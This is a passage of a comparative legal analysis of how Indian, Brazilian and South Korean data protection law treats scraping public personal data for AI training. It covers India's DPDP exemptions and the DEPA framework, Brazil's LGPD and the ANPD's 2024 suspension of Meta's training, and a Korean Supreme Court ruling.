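Section 17(3) lets the government exempt chosen controllers, including start-ups, from some duties, such as those on notice, erasure and access. It doesn't remove the requirement for consent or a listed use, so an exempt start-up would still need one of these to lawfully scrape personal data outside the exclusion.

Section 17(5) goes much further, letting the government declare by notification that "any provision" of the Act does not apply to a controller or a class of controllers, for whatever period it chooses. The government must do so within five years of commencement. That deadline should fall in May 2032, because the Act counts commencement separately for each provision and section 17 begins in May 2027. The deadline applies only to the notification, so an exemption granted in 2031 could last well beyond it. Section 17(5) sets no criteria, and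 the Act doesn't require the government to lay these notifications before Parliament, although it does require this for rules and for restrictions on sending data abroad.

The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), the industry group that complained about section 3, wants the government to use this power. When it asked MeitY for an amendment in August 2025, it also proposed an interim exemption for controllers "processing personal data solely for training or fine-tuning of AI models" (quoted in Business Today's *IAMAI seeks exemption for AI firms from certain data privacy rules*, 2025). IAMAI argued that restrictions would slow innovation and burden start-ups most.

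IAMAI had complained about public data, but the proposed interim exemption isn't limited to public data. Taken literally, it would also cover hospital records and private messages, and would lift the Act's security duties from any company that used such data only for training. The industry wanted an exemption even though section 17(2)(b) was already in the Act, which suggests that companies doubt whether their training counts as research.

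Two of IAMAI's members disagreed. Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training* reports that the mobile operator Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment, which runs Sony's Indian television channels, held "divergent views", but does not give their reasons. Both companies hold data or content of their own and may have less to gain from free access to everyone else's, but that is a guess. In the same week, the National Payments Corporation of India, Google Pay, PhonePe and Amazon Pay also sought special treatment, asking for relief under section 17(5).

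Bansal (2025), in *IAMAI Bats For DPDP Act’s Exemption For AI Training*, wrote that IAMAI avoided deeper questions by presenting the exemption as a matter of keeping pace with the United States and China. One such question is who would lose from the exemption. The Act already excludes self-published data, so an exemption for training on public data would mainly affect people whose information someone else posted, such as the nurse's colleague and the patients. The policy experts in Storyboard18's report side with the industry, arguing that consent-based laws have struggled to prevent breaches even in more mature systems. That may be true, but breaches are mostly security failures, and the interim proposal would remove the security duties too.

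The 2025 Rules, which MeitY issued three months after the request, contain no exemption for training. Ministers had already told Parliament that scrapers need consent, and the Rules did not change that position. Since then, the government has focused mainly on a different kind of data.

### DEPA and the data that isn't on the web

On 30 October 2026 MeitY's top official, S. Krishnan, unveiled a handbook for the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) describes it as a draft framework, prepared with the think tank iSPIRT, for training models on data that hospitals, banks and public agencies do not currently share. The handbook estimates the potential value to India's economy at $500 billion by 2030. The framework covers bulk data with identifying details removed.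 An older branch of DEPA lets people share their own records by consent, for example when applying for a loan.

A hospital describes its dataset on an exchange platform, and a developer that wants to use it signs a machine-readable electronic contract. The contract specifies which data the developer may use, for what purpose and on what conditions. The developer then sends its training code to run in a "confidential clean room", an isolated computing environment. The developer receives the trained model but never the records. According to iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*, a ledger records the dataset descriptions, the contract signatures, the proof that the clean room was genuine and how much of the privacy budget was used.

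That budget comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can depend on any one person. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less the result reveals about whether a given patient was in the data. With ε at 0.1 and δ near zero, including her record can make any outcome at most about 10% more likely. Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on the model and adding random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Each training run uses up part of the total ε and δ allowed.

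So hospitals must prepare the data and keep custody of it, and developers must accept limits on what they use the data for, noise added during training, and an audit trail. Abrar (2026), in *India's DEPA Framework*, reports plans for pilots in finance and healthcare, followed by cross-border agreements.

DEPA makes training safer, but it doesn't supply a legal basis. The handbook warns that simple anonymisation fails because people can be re-identified, so some of the data may still be personal data under the Act. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva also advises organisations not to assume that partly anonymised datasets fall outside the Act. A patient's consent to treatment does not cover model training, so the hospital would still need her consent to training or the research exemption. DEPA's controls would help the hospital meet the exemption's security standard.

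iSPIRT accepts that DEPA can't replace consent where the law requires it, but argues against making individual consent the only safeguard. Its best evidence is a Canadian stroke registry that required hospitals to obtain each patient's consent. Among patients who consented, 6.9% died in hospital, against 21.7% of those who did not, so a registry built on consent alone would have badly understated how deadly strokes are. This is a strong argument for letting medical researchers use records without individual consent, which section 17(2)(b) already does. It has much less force for a commercial chatbot, which doesn't need a representative sample of anyone's private life.

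DEPA offers almost nothing for web data. iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* starts from the view that public data is "running dry" and that the next advances will need proprietary data. The design depends on a custodian who holds the records, can sign a contract and can keep the originals in a controlled environment. Nobody has that control over a public blog. iSPIRT counts unlicensed scraping among the extractive practices of today's AI economy, but DEPA doesn't restrict it. A hospital could use a clean room to protect its patient file during training. Once the file has leaked and the nurse has copied names from it onto her blog, a developer can scrape them without signing a contract, and must again rely on consent, section 7 or the research exemption.

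## How does Brazil's LGPD treat personal data that is already public?

Brazil's LGPD still applies to personal data after it becomes public. India's Act stops protecting the nurse's phone number because she posted it herself. In Brazil, a developer who copies it needs a legal basis, must use no more data than the purpose requires, and must respect her rights as a data subject. But the LGPD also has a general legitimate-interests basis, which India's Act lacks. A developer who can't ask for consent can therefore rely on that basis for ordinary personal data, though not for sensitive data.

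The law also covers developers abroad if they serve people in Brazil or collect data from people while they are there. Purely journalistic and artistic work is exempt, so Brazilian reporters don't need a public-data exception to quote a politician's post. Purely academic work still needs a legal basis.

### Three paragraphs of article 7

Article 7 lists the ten legal bases and then deals with public data in three paragraphs. The official Portuguese text is Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018).

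- Paragraph 3 applies to all publicly accessible personal data, whoever published it. Anyone who processes it must consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making it available.
- Paragraph 4 waives consent for data that the data subject has made "manifestly" public, but preserves her rights and the law's principles.
- Paragraph 7, which Congress added in 2019, permits processing of such data for new purposes. These must be legitimate and specific, and the controller must still respect the data subject's rights and the law's principles.

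Paragraph 7 matters for AI training because it allows public data to be processed for new purposes, whereas article 6 forbids later processing that is incompatible with the purposes the data subject was told about. A blogger in 2015, for example, was not told that her posts might train a chatbot. But paragraph 7 also requires respect for the law's principles, which include the article 6 rule, so the permission is partly circular. The most workable reading is that a new purpose may differ from the original one but must not defeat the reason for publication. Courts publish judgments so that people can see how judges decide cases. Using them to teach a model legal Portuguese fits that reason fairly well, but using them to compile a blacklist of workers who sued their employers does not.

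It is less clear whether paragraph 4 is itself a legal basis. On one view, the data subject's own publication takes the place of consent, so a developer needs no other basis to use the data. Article 18 gives this view some support, since it refers to processing "based on" one of the cases where the law waives consent. On the other view, paragraph 4 only removes the need for consent, and the developer must still rely on one of the other nine bases. But this reading would give the paragraph almost no effect, because a controller with another basis never needed consent.

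The second view is still the safer one for developers, because the ANPD's technology unit took it in a 2024 study of generative AI. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Brazil’s ANPD Preliminary Study on Generative AI highlights the dual nature*, the unit's position is that any scraping that captures personal data must have a legal basis under article 7 or 11 and respect good faith, purpose limitation and necessity.

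### The nurse's page in Brazil

If a nurse posts her phone number online so that readers can reach her, she has made it manifestly public, and the LGPD does not require her consent to process it. But a developer relying on legitimate interests may process only strictly necessary data. Training a language model does not require her number, so the developer should remove it.

The colleague's illness is health data, and she didn't publish it. The developer would need her specific consent or one of the narrow exceptions in article 11, none of which fits a commercial chatbot.

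The developer has no better case for using the patients' names. Paragraph 3 requires the developer to consider what justified making the data available, and nothing justified the leak. The names are also health data if the page reveals that they came from a patient file. Even if it doesn't, the patients' interest in keeping their names from spreading further easily outweighs the developer's interest in a few more words of text.

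Paragraph 3 fits the register entry better than it fits the other items. The registrar published the entry so that the public could check who is qualified to practise. Under paragraph 7, a developer may use it for another purpose if that purpose is specific and the developer has a legal basis. Legitimate interests is a plausible basis for using a name and a registration number. It hardly matters to this analysis that the nurse reposted the entry, whereas in India the repost raises the question of whose publication counts.

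Brazilian law therefore makes it less important who published the data. Anyone scraping data doesn't have to prove who uploaded each item before using any of it, but does have to know what kind of data they hold. Software is better at recognising a phone number or a diagnosis than at working out who posted it.

### Legitimate interests, step by step

Article 10 sets conditions for relying on legitimate interests. The purpose must be legitimate and arise from a concrete situation, the data must be strictly necessary, and the controller must take steps to make the processing transparent. The ANPD can also demand an impact assessment. Article 37 requires controllers to keep records of their processing, especially when they rely on this basis.

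An ANPD guide from February 2024 divides the assessment into three stages: purpose, necessity, and a balancing of interests that takes safeguards into account. Suppose a developer wants to train a general chatbot on a billion Portuguese-language web pages.

1. **Purpose.** "Improving artificial intelligence" is too vague. "Training a Portuguese-language model to offer as a chatbot" is lawful and concrete, and article 10 expressly counts the support and promotion of the controller's own activities as legitimate. Most developers should pass this stage.
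2. **Necessity.** The model needs a huge number of sentences but very few private identities. Names can't all go, because a model that has never read about presidents, novelists or footballers would be a poor chatbot. Phone numbers, home addresses and tax numbers of private people can go. Say that one page in fifty contains a private phone number (an invented figure). The crawl then holds 20 million, and a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 200,000. The developer would have to show that it used a reasonable filter and that a smaller or licensed corpus would not have served.
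3. **Balancing and safeguards.** On the developer's side are a useful product and, for a language with less text online than English, the cost of leaving much of it out. On the other side are people who wrote for a small audience, don't know about the copying, and could find their details in a model's answer. Removing duplicates, which makes memorisation less likely, would help the developer's case. So would blocking outputs about private people, publishing a clear notice, and letting people opt out before training starts.

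A raw crawl fails at the second stage, so the balancing does not decide the outcome. A filtered corpus of ordinary data has a reasonable chance of passing, depending largely on what people can legitimately expect. A developer could argue that by 2026 everyone knows public pages are used to train chatbots, but this argument is weak for a post written in 2012. If it were accepted in general, companies could make a practice lawful by doing it often enough.

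Transparency requirements are easier to meet in Brazil than under the GDPR, which normally requires individual notice. Article 9 of the LGPD gives people a right to clear and prominent information about the processing but does not expressly require contacting each person, so a public notice may be enough. But a person who has never heard of the developer won't look for its notice.

The right to object is also narrow, because article 18 lets a person oppose processing that doesn't rest on consent only if the controller has broken the law. An opt-out offered to everyone goes beyond what article 18 requires, so it has some value as a safeguard. The ANPD's 2024 order against Meta addressed several of these points.

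### Sensitive facts in ordinary text

Article 11 does not include legitimate interests as a legal basis. Consent must be specific, set apart from other terms and given for specific purposes. The other legal bases apply only where processing is indispensable for one of seven aims, including legal obligations, the protection of life, health care by professionals and fraud prevention in identity checks. Leaving out legitimate interests makes sense because that basis lets the controller make the first decision on whether its own interests justify the processing, and the harm from wrongly using data such as someone's HIV status is hard to undo.

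One of the seven aims is research, but only by a "research body". Article 5 defines this as a public body or nonprofit established under Brazilian law, with its seat in Brazil and research among its stated aims. A Brazilian university could use this ground but would have to anonymise the data wherever possible. A company or an American nonprofit like Common Crawl could not use it. India's research exemption has no such limit.

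Article 11, which covers sensitive data, also has no equivalent of article 7's paragraph 4. That paragraph waives the consent requirement for manifestly public data, but only the consent "provided for in the caput of this article", meaning the opening list of article 7. Read literally, the LGPD therefore requires a developer to get specific consent to train on a man's blog post about his own diabetes. India's Act excludes the same post, and the GDPR lifts its ban on processing sensitive data in such a case, so the LGPD is the strictest of the three on this point.

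A court could apply article 7, paragraph 4 to sensitive data by analogy, reasoning that someone who posts publicly about their diabetes has made as clear a choice as someone who ticks a consent box. But article 11 requires consent for specific purposes, and the post doesn't mention any. The literal reading seems better, even though it has awkward results, such as putting a company that archives old blogs in breach.

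The bigger difficulty is that sensitive facts turn up everywhere in ordinary writing. A parish newsletter reveals religion, an obituary names a disease, and a wedding post may disclose sexual orientation. Article 11 also covers processing that *reveals* sensitive data and could harm the person, so it can reach a sentence that never states the fact directly. A developer can respond in three ways:

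- It can drop every passage that seems to contain sensitive data. This is crude, and it would remove much of what people write about illness, faith and politics.
- It can remove the name and keep the fact. The law treats such facts as sensitive only when they are linked to a person, so "a nurse in the north has lupus" may be harmless where the same sentence with her name is not. The link has to be truly broken, though, and in a small town the job title may identify her anyway.
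- It can argue that training doesn't reveal anything, because the model learns patterns and doesn't file away facts. This argument is weak where the text states the fact outright, since that is sensitive data by definition, and weaker still if the model later repeats it.

Taken literally, article 11 makes almost any web-scale corpus partly unlawful, even after filtering. The CommonPool sample contained 142 items that tied a full name to a sensitive fact, which implies roughly 142,000 in the whole dataset. A filter that caught 99% of them would still leave about 1,400.

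Selling such a corpus is riskier than building one. Article 11 prohibits controllers from sharing health data with each other for economic gain, except in connection with health services, and consent is not among the general exceptions. A data broker that sells a scraped corpus containing the colleague's illness could therefore breach this rule even with her consent. The ANPD's technology unit also thinks that sharing a pre-trained model tends to involve sharing the data "mathematically present" in it (the Future of Privacy Forum's translation of the study). If that is right, the prohibition might extend to selling a model that has memorised health data, although the LGPD does not address this directly.

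### Children

Article 14 requires anyone who processes the data of children or adolescents to act in their best interest. For children, whom Brazilian law defines as people under 12, it also requires specific consent from a parent or guardian. Without that consent, a controller may collect a child's data only to protect the child or, once, to contact the parents, and may not pass it on.

On that wording alone, a scraper could never lawfully keep a photograph of a seven-year-old. The ANPD relaxed the position in a May 2023 statement that controllers may process children's and adolescents' data on any basis in article 7 or 11, provided that the young person's best interest prevails in the particular case. The statement helped schools and clinics, which often have good reasons to process data without asking a parent each time, but it is less helpful to scrapers. A developer would have to explain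 how a particular child benefits from being in its corpus, and improving a chatbot for everyone is a weak justification.

Legitimate interests could not be the legal basis for using CommonPool's photograph of the unconscious child, even under the ANPD's more flexible approach, because the photograph is both a child's data and health data.

The ANPD had planned separate work on children's data but dropped it from its agenda after Congress passed the ECA Digital, a law on children's online safety, in 2025. The agency may deal with the subject when it writes rules to implement that law, according to Machado and Vieira (2026) in *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026*. The related item proposed for 2027 and 2028 covers children who talk to chatbots, but not children whose photographs and school reports end up in training data, who may be the larger group.

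### What the ANPD's study settles

The 2024 study is the closest thing to an official position on scraping. The ANPD's technology unit published it on 29 November 2024, and the ANPD released the English version on 21 July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the study offers no formal legal guidance, so developers can't rely on it as a defence and the ANPD can't punish anyone for departing from it.

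The study mostly follows the statute. It treats public personal data as covered by the LGPD and recommends anonymising data, or collecting only what is needed, before training begins. It also recommends that developers make reasonable efforts to limit the amount and type of data, and keep detailed documentation as a first step towards transparency. The study describes how a scraper can copy a post into an open repository before the person deletes it or asks the website to delete it, a problem that statutory rights don't easily address.

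According to the study, people who type other people's data into a chatbot may also become controllers or processors, with the duties and penalties that follow. But the unit warns against shifting all responsibility onto users.

The study doesn't settle when legitimate interests can support training, which is the question that matters most to developers. It treats a legal basis as required but doesn't work through the balancing test for a web corpus. It also doesn't resolve how necessity applies to a general-purpose model, which by design has no single task for judging how much data it needs.

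### Guidance on training and scraping

Binding rules or detailed guidance are unlikely before the second half of 2028. The ANPD opened its AI project in May 2024 and asked for public comments that November. By 30 June 2026, according to Machado and Vieira, staff were still drafting a proposal. On 30 December 2025, the ANPD began a separate project on data aggregators, companies that compile profiles from many sources, often by scraping. The project was meant to clarify the aggregators' legal bases and the limits on using public data, including data that people have made manifestly public. Six months later, its impact analysis was at an early stage.

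The agency then proposed to narrow one project and close the other. In a technical note on its plans for 2027 and 2028, ANPD staff wrote that they had limited the AI project to generative AI because the subject is complex (ANPD, 2026). The project would cover how developers may use legitimate interests for training, what safeguards apply to sensitive data in training, and how transparency, governance and data subjects' rights work in this setting. ANPD's draft *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028* schedules an impact analysis for the second half of 2027, a consultation for early 2028 and final approval for late 2028.

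In the item on sensitive data, staff propose to define safeguards for using such data in training, which suggests that they expect some of this use to continue. But the agency can't add a legal basis to article 11, so its guidance would have to work within the existing text, for instance by explaining when a fact in a corpus is no longer linked to a person.

The aggregators project would become part of the guidance on credit protection, another of the ten legal bases. The staff reasoned that credit bureaus are in practice aggregators, and that the generative AI project would deal with some of the remaining questions. This is simpler for the agency but worse for others, because the draft mentions scraping only in connection with credit-risk analysis. A company that scrapes public profiles for another purpose, and doesn't train generative models, might get no guidance from either project.

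ANPD (2026) invited comments on the draft from 1 September to 16 October. The National Data Protection Council, an advisory body that includes business and civil society representatives, had already asked for rules on data throughout the life of an AI system and for the LGPD to be coordinated with the future AI law on web scraping and the use of public databases. ANPD staff had themselves scraped 2,030 articles from 31 specialist sources to choose their priorities, limiting their requests and following each site's access policies. They found that 67% of the articles mentioned AI.

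Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, reported on 6 November that the agency's first president was leaving after six years, with essential LGPD regulations still pending.

### The AI bill

Congress could settle some of these questions sooner, but it has been slow as well. Bill PL 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024, would create a general legal framework for AI in Brazil. The Senate's version deals with training data mainly through copyright. Developers would have to disclose which protected works they used, and rights holders could refuse the use of their works or be paid for it. This would help the nurse, because copyright protects her blog, but not the colleague and the patients, who wrote none of it.

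The bill has since been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because the Chamber's text was still in preparation and needed the Senate's agreement (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July, the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026). In late August, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (PB Agora, 2026) still described deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur, the member responsible for the Chamber's text. That text could differ from the Senate's on training data.

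A smaller bill, PL 6706/25, addresses personal data directly. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved a version that would amend Brazil's main internet law so that data protection rules also apply to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. This would change little, because the LGPD already covers any processing of personal data, including training. Developers and data subjects lack a rule on when legitimate interests is a sufficient legal basis, and the bill would not supply one.

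## What happened when Brazil's regulator stopped Meta from training on users' posts?

On 2 July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using personal data in Brazil to train generative AI. On 30 August it let the company resume, because Meta had promised clearer notice and an easier opt-out, but kept the ban on using data about people under 18. Both decisions were provisional. The ANPD was trying to prevent harm while it investigated, and it put off the main legal question of whether legitimate interests can justify this kind of training.

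### The new privacy policy

On 22 May 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, wrote on its Brazilian blog that it might use publicly shared information, including "public posts or photos and their captions", for some of its generative AI features (The Brazilian Report, 2024). Lima and Augustini write in *O caso ANPD v. Meta* that Meta would train its Llama 3 model on everything people had published on Facebook and Instagram, including videos, and would leave out only private messages. The policy took effect on 26 June. Meta cited the legitimate interests of the company, its users and third parties as its legal basis.

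Meta planned the same change in Europe but announced it differently, telling users in the European Union and the United Kingdom on 4 June by email and through its apps. After the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to 11 national regulators and Ireland's data protection commission objected, Meta paused the plan in the EU on 14 June but went ahead in Brazil.

Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, complained to the ANPD on the day the policy took effect (Idec, 2024). It later claimed that its complaint had led to the order, a claim recorded in an ANPD technical note (ANPD, 2025). The complaint seems to be only part of the reason, since the agency had promised to act about a week before receiving it, according to The Brazilian Report.

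### The order of 2 July

The ANPD's board adopted the reasoning of one of its directors, Miriam Wimmer, whose vote drew on a technical report by the agency's inspectors. The order suspended the part of the policy on AI training. It also barred Meta from processing personal data for that purpose in any of its products. Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data for Meta AI* (2024) points out that this protected people who don't use Meta's platforms, many of whom appear in other people's posts.

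Meta had five working days to comply, after which it would owe R$50,000 (about US$8,800) a day. Even if the fine had run for all 59 days before the order was lifted, it would have come to just under R$3 million, a trivial sum for Meta, so the prohibition itself mattered far more.

The order was a preventive measure, which the ANPD can issue before proving that a company broke the law. In her vote, Wimmer identified likely breaches and concluded that they created an "imminent risk of causing serious and irreparable or difficult to repair damage", as translated in Azevedo Sette's *AI and Personal Data*. Her reasons concerned the legal basis, the notice, the opt-out and the protection of children.

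The LGPD does not allow legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing sensitive data. Wimmer reasoned that photos, recordings, texts and videos can reveal a person's politics, religion or sexuality, so Meta's training data probably included sensitive data. *Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024), a Data Privacy Brasil statement welcoming the order, quotes her as seeing strong indications that legitimate interests did not cover the training. This was her most far-reaching objection because it applies to almost any collection of social media posts, however well the company informs its users.

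**Users' expectations.** A company that relies on legitimate interests must respect what people can legitimately expect, even when no sensitive data is involved. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, which follows the case through all three decisions, the ANPD thought users could not have expected Meta to train AI on their posts. They had mostly posted to keep in touch with family and friends, often long before the policy changed. Meta could fairly reply that the posts were public, but a user who let strangers see her holiday photos in 2012 had not necessarily accepted that a company would build a product from them, and could hardly have imagined it. The argument is weaker for a politician or a celebrity who posts to reach everyone, and the ANPD does not seem to have treated such accounts separately.

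Meta told Europeans about the change through emails and app notifications, but Brazilians could learn of it only by looking in Meta's online privacy centre or on its blog. The inspectors thought that non-users were even worse off, since they had less reason to look there. This objection to Meta's notice does not depend on any theory about AI, because Meta had already written a notice and had a way to send it, but did not use them in Brazil.

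**The opt-out.** European users could reach the objection form in three clicks. Lima and Augustini list what a Brazilian had to do on Instagram:

1. open her profile and tap the three lines in the top corner;
2. scroll to the bottom and tap "About";
3. choose "Privacy Policy";
4. tap another three-line icon, next to the magnifying glass;
5. choose "Other policies and articles";
6. scroll down to the article on how Meta uses information for generative AI;
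7. find the passage on privacy and generative AI, and tap the link about the right to object;
8. fill in a form, explain why she objected, and send it.

Few people would find this path by accident. The ANPD also had reason to be impatient, because in its 2021 review of WhatsApp's privacy policy it had already recommended that the company make it easier for people to exercise their rights.

Wimmer's concern with the opt-out goes beyond the LGPD's narrow right to object. In effect, the ANPD treated a usable opt-out as part of what makes it fair to rely on legitimate interests. That gave Meta's users a practical way to refuse even if the training was lawful.

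### Children's photographs

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explanation of the ANPD's guidance, a company that relies on legitimate interests to use children's data must document what it considered the children's best interest to be, how it weighed that interest against its own, and why the processing does not put them at excessive risk. Meta's policy did not explain how training would benefit children and included no measures to reduce the risks.

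Accounts of the vote differ on parental consent. Lima and Augustini read Wimmer as also faulting Meta for not showing that parents had agreed. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a looser test, under which Meta could rely on legitimate interests if it did the balancing test properly. This reading fits better with the ANPD's May 2023 statement.

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported that LAION-5B, the image dataset that preceded CommonPool, contained photographs of identifiable Brazilian children. It warned that this exposed them to deepfakes and other exploitation. Lima and Augustini do not mention the finding in their account of the vote, so it is better seen as background to the order than as one of its grounds. The finding also concerned a different organisation's dataset, which an order addressed to Meta could not affect.

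Even so, the finding helps explain why rules about children's own accounts are not enough. Lima and Augustini discuss "sharenting", parents' habit of posting pictures and stories of their children. A seven-year-old with no account can appear in hundreds of public posts by her parents, grandparents and school. A company that excluded all minors' accounts would still collect photographs of her.

### Meta's reply and the decision of 10 July

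Meta said its policy complied with Brazilian law. According to VCPost's *Brazil Orders Meta to Cease Using Personal Data for AI Training* (2024), the company told the Associated Press that the decision would hold back competition in AI and delay the technology's benefits for Brazilians, and pointed out that users could opt out. BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil* quotes Meta as calling the order a "setback for innovation". Meta had made a similar complaint in Europe a few weeks earlier, where it also said it was more open about its training than Google and OpenAI.

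Meta's reply did not answer the objections about notice and the opt-out. Meta could have met both within days by giving Brazilians what it had already built for Europeans. Delay does have real drawbacks, though, and an AI model trained without Brazilian posts might well be worse at Brazilian Portuguese.

Meta asked the ANPD to lift the suspension or, failing that, to give it more time to certify that it had stopped the processing. On 10 July the board refused to lift it. Director Joacil Rael, who wrote the reasoning this time, acknowledged that Meta intended to adopt safeguards, but the company had not given a date for any of them or shown that any were in place. The board wanted a work plan with a timetable before it would reconsider the request.

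The ANPD gave Meta five more working days after accepting its argument that confirming a complete halt within the original deadline was "technically unfeasible". The decision does not explain why, although the difficulty affects what such an order can achieve. A regulator that tells a company to stop training on certain data depends heavily on the company to know where the data is and which systems are using it.

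### Training resumes for adults

Meta submitted its plan, and on 30 August the ANPD approved it and lifted the suspension for adults' data. The decision does not set out the plan in full, but the Future of Privacy Forum and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, describe its main commitments. Meta undertook to:

- notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the new processing began;
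- give both users and non-users a link to an opt-out form that took fewer clicks to reach;
- explain the training more precisely in its privacy policy and in banners on its privacy pages;
- pseudonymise data during the pre-training phase, which means replacing names and other identifiers so that nobody can recognise a person without extra information kept apart;
- take security measures to prevent anyone from re-identifying people.

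Meta began sending the notices on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024). If it kept its promise, the new processing could not start before early October, more than three months after the policy first took effect. Brazilians also got more warning than Europeans had received in June, when Meta planned to start 22 days after its message.

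These commitments dealt well with the notice and the opt-out for active users, but did less for everyone else. If the nurse had published her page as a public Facebook post, she would get an email and could object. Her colleague, if she has no account, would get no message. She could still use the form, but only if she heard about it and knew that the post about her illness existed. The patients from the leaked file would be in the same position, and it is unclear how Meta would find every post that mentions a non-user who objects.

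Old posts are a similar problem. People who see a notice in 2024 can opt out of training on something they wrote in 2012. But people who have abandoned their accounts may never see the notice, and under the plan Meta may train on their posts unless they object. The ANPD had found that users could not have expected the training, partly because the posts were old, yet it accepted a remedy that works best for people who still check their accounts.

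The commitments barely addressed the objection about sensitive data. A person who does not opt out has not given the specific consent that article 11 normally requires. Pseudonymisation might help with some text by separating sensitive facts from names, but it does much less for a photograph of someone's face at a political rally or in a church.

If Wimmer was right in July, Meta's training probably still lacked a legal basis for part of its data in September. But the ANPD's test in July and August was whether the processing threatened serious harm that would be hard to undo. It concluded that Meta's safeguards had removed that danger for adults, but it did not rule that the training was lawful. That test is defensible for an emergency procedure, but it means that other developers cannot treat the August decision as approval of their own training.

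### The ban for under-18s

The ANPD kept the suspension for personal data about anyone under 18. As worded, the ban covers a child who appears in her mother's photographs as well as a teenager with her own account. Meta can comply fairly easily for teenagers with accounts by excluding users who have declared an age under 18, though some children lie about their age.

Excluding the data of children who appear in photographs is much harder. Meta would have to drop every picture that might show a minor, or use software to estimate the ages of the people shown, which means analysing children's faces to protect them. Captions such as "Pedro starts school today" would need a separate filter. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the August decision gives no details of how Meta was to comply. Without these, outsiders can't judge whether the ban keeps all children's data out of the models or only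 data from children's own accounts.

The ANPD evidently considers the ban an achievement. Its *Relatório de Ciclo de Monitoramento*, which reviews its inspection work from July 2023 to June 2025, presents the halt to training on minors' data as a result of its inspections of generative AI.

### The questions the ANPD left open

In its August decision, the ANPD expressly left open whether legitimate interests can support training at all. It deferred that question to the main inspection, where it would need more evidence that Meta's safeguards work, including for sensitive data. The answer matters to every developer that cannot ask people for consent, but the ANPD's draft agenda schedules final guidance only in late 2028.

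A ban on future training does not help a child whose photograph has already been used to train a model. Meta's policy was in force for six days before the order, and Meta then had time to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the decisions do not establish whether Meta trained on public posts before the suspension, or what should happen to any data it used, including sensitive data and data about children.

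Meta's policy relied on legitimate interests for publicly available information in general, but the ANPD's reasoning about people's expectations concerned those who post on Facebook and Instagram. The ANPD did not address whether its analysis would change for data that Meta collected elsewhere on the web.

Scraping the open web could be seen as either easier or harder to justify than Meta's use of posts on its own platforms. A platform has a relationship with its users, who may feel betrayed if it puts their posts to a new use, while someone who writes on an open website has no such arrangement with any company. But that relationship also lets a platform email people and offer them an opt-out. A developer that scrapes a blog usually can't notify anyone individually, so it couldn't offer the main safeguard that persuaded the ANPD in August. On that reasoning, scraping should be harder to justify.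 The ANPD had planned to set out parameters for scraping in the first half of 2025, but listed that work as overdue in its annual report for the year.

### Whether the main inspection has ended

The inspection appears to be unfinished. The ANPD does not seem to have announced a result, and its 2025 technical note treated the inspection as still under way. Idec and Instituto Alana, which campaigns for children's rights, had asked to take part, and the ANPD's staff used their requests to draft general rules on outside participants.

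The note proposed letting organisations with relevant expertise contribute even if, like Idec, they had made the original complaint. They could normally make only one submission, within 40 working days of being admitted, and could see only the public documents in the file. This reasonably protects Meta's trade secrets but limits what outside groups can check, because Meta would probably want to keep details such as how it pseudonymises posts or screens out children confidential.

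If the ANPD found after its inspection that Meta had broken the LGPD, it would have to open separate proceedings to sanction the company, and Meta could defend itself in them. The case could therefore continue after the inspection ended.

Since 10 November 2025 the ANPD has run a public dashboard of its proceedings and sanctions (Cesar, 2025, *ANPD Launches Oversight Dashboard To Monitor Data Protection Regulation*), and any formal closure of the case should appear there. Until the agency rules, its latest known position on Meta's training remains the decision of 30 August 2024, which allows Meta to use adults' public posts on the conditions it accepted and forbids it to use children's data.

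## How do South Korea and Japan let developers train on public data without consent?

South Korea and Japan both let developers train on ordinary public personal data without consent. In South Korea, developers rely on legitimate interests, which the regulator has accepted in non-binding guidelines as a basis for AI training. In Japan, a company can collect ordinary personal data without permission as long as it makes its purpose known. Sensitive data generally still requires consent in both countries. In the summer of 2026, both parliaments loosened the rules for AI developers, but neither change is in force yet.

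### The law professor's profile

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) does not exclude public data from its scope. On 17 August 2016, the Supreme Court decided a case about how far consent matters for such data. Lawnb, a legal information company, sold access to profiles of people in the legal world, including a law professor. It had copied his name, date of birth, photograph, post, education and career, mainly from his university's public website. He had not consented, and he sued.

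The court ruled against the professor, reasoning that someone who agrees to his data being public has in effect accepted some use of it by others. A company therefore needs no separate consent for uses he can objectively be taken to have accepted. To decide which uses those are, a court looks at the kind of data, how widely it was available, why it was public, and whether the company's use departs from that purpose. Here, the university's page and Lawnb's database both told people about the professor's career. The court also weighed the professor's control over his data against the public's interest in the information and the company's freedom to do business, and it did not think that charging for access made the copying unlawful.

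The ruling gives AI developers only limited help. A directory of lawyers serves much the same purpose as a professor's web page, but a chatbot doesn't. The reasoning also doesn't cover data that someone else posted without the data subject's agreement. A developer would have to judge page by page what each author had accepted, which is as impractical as working out, under India's Act, who published each item.

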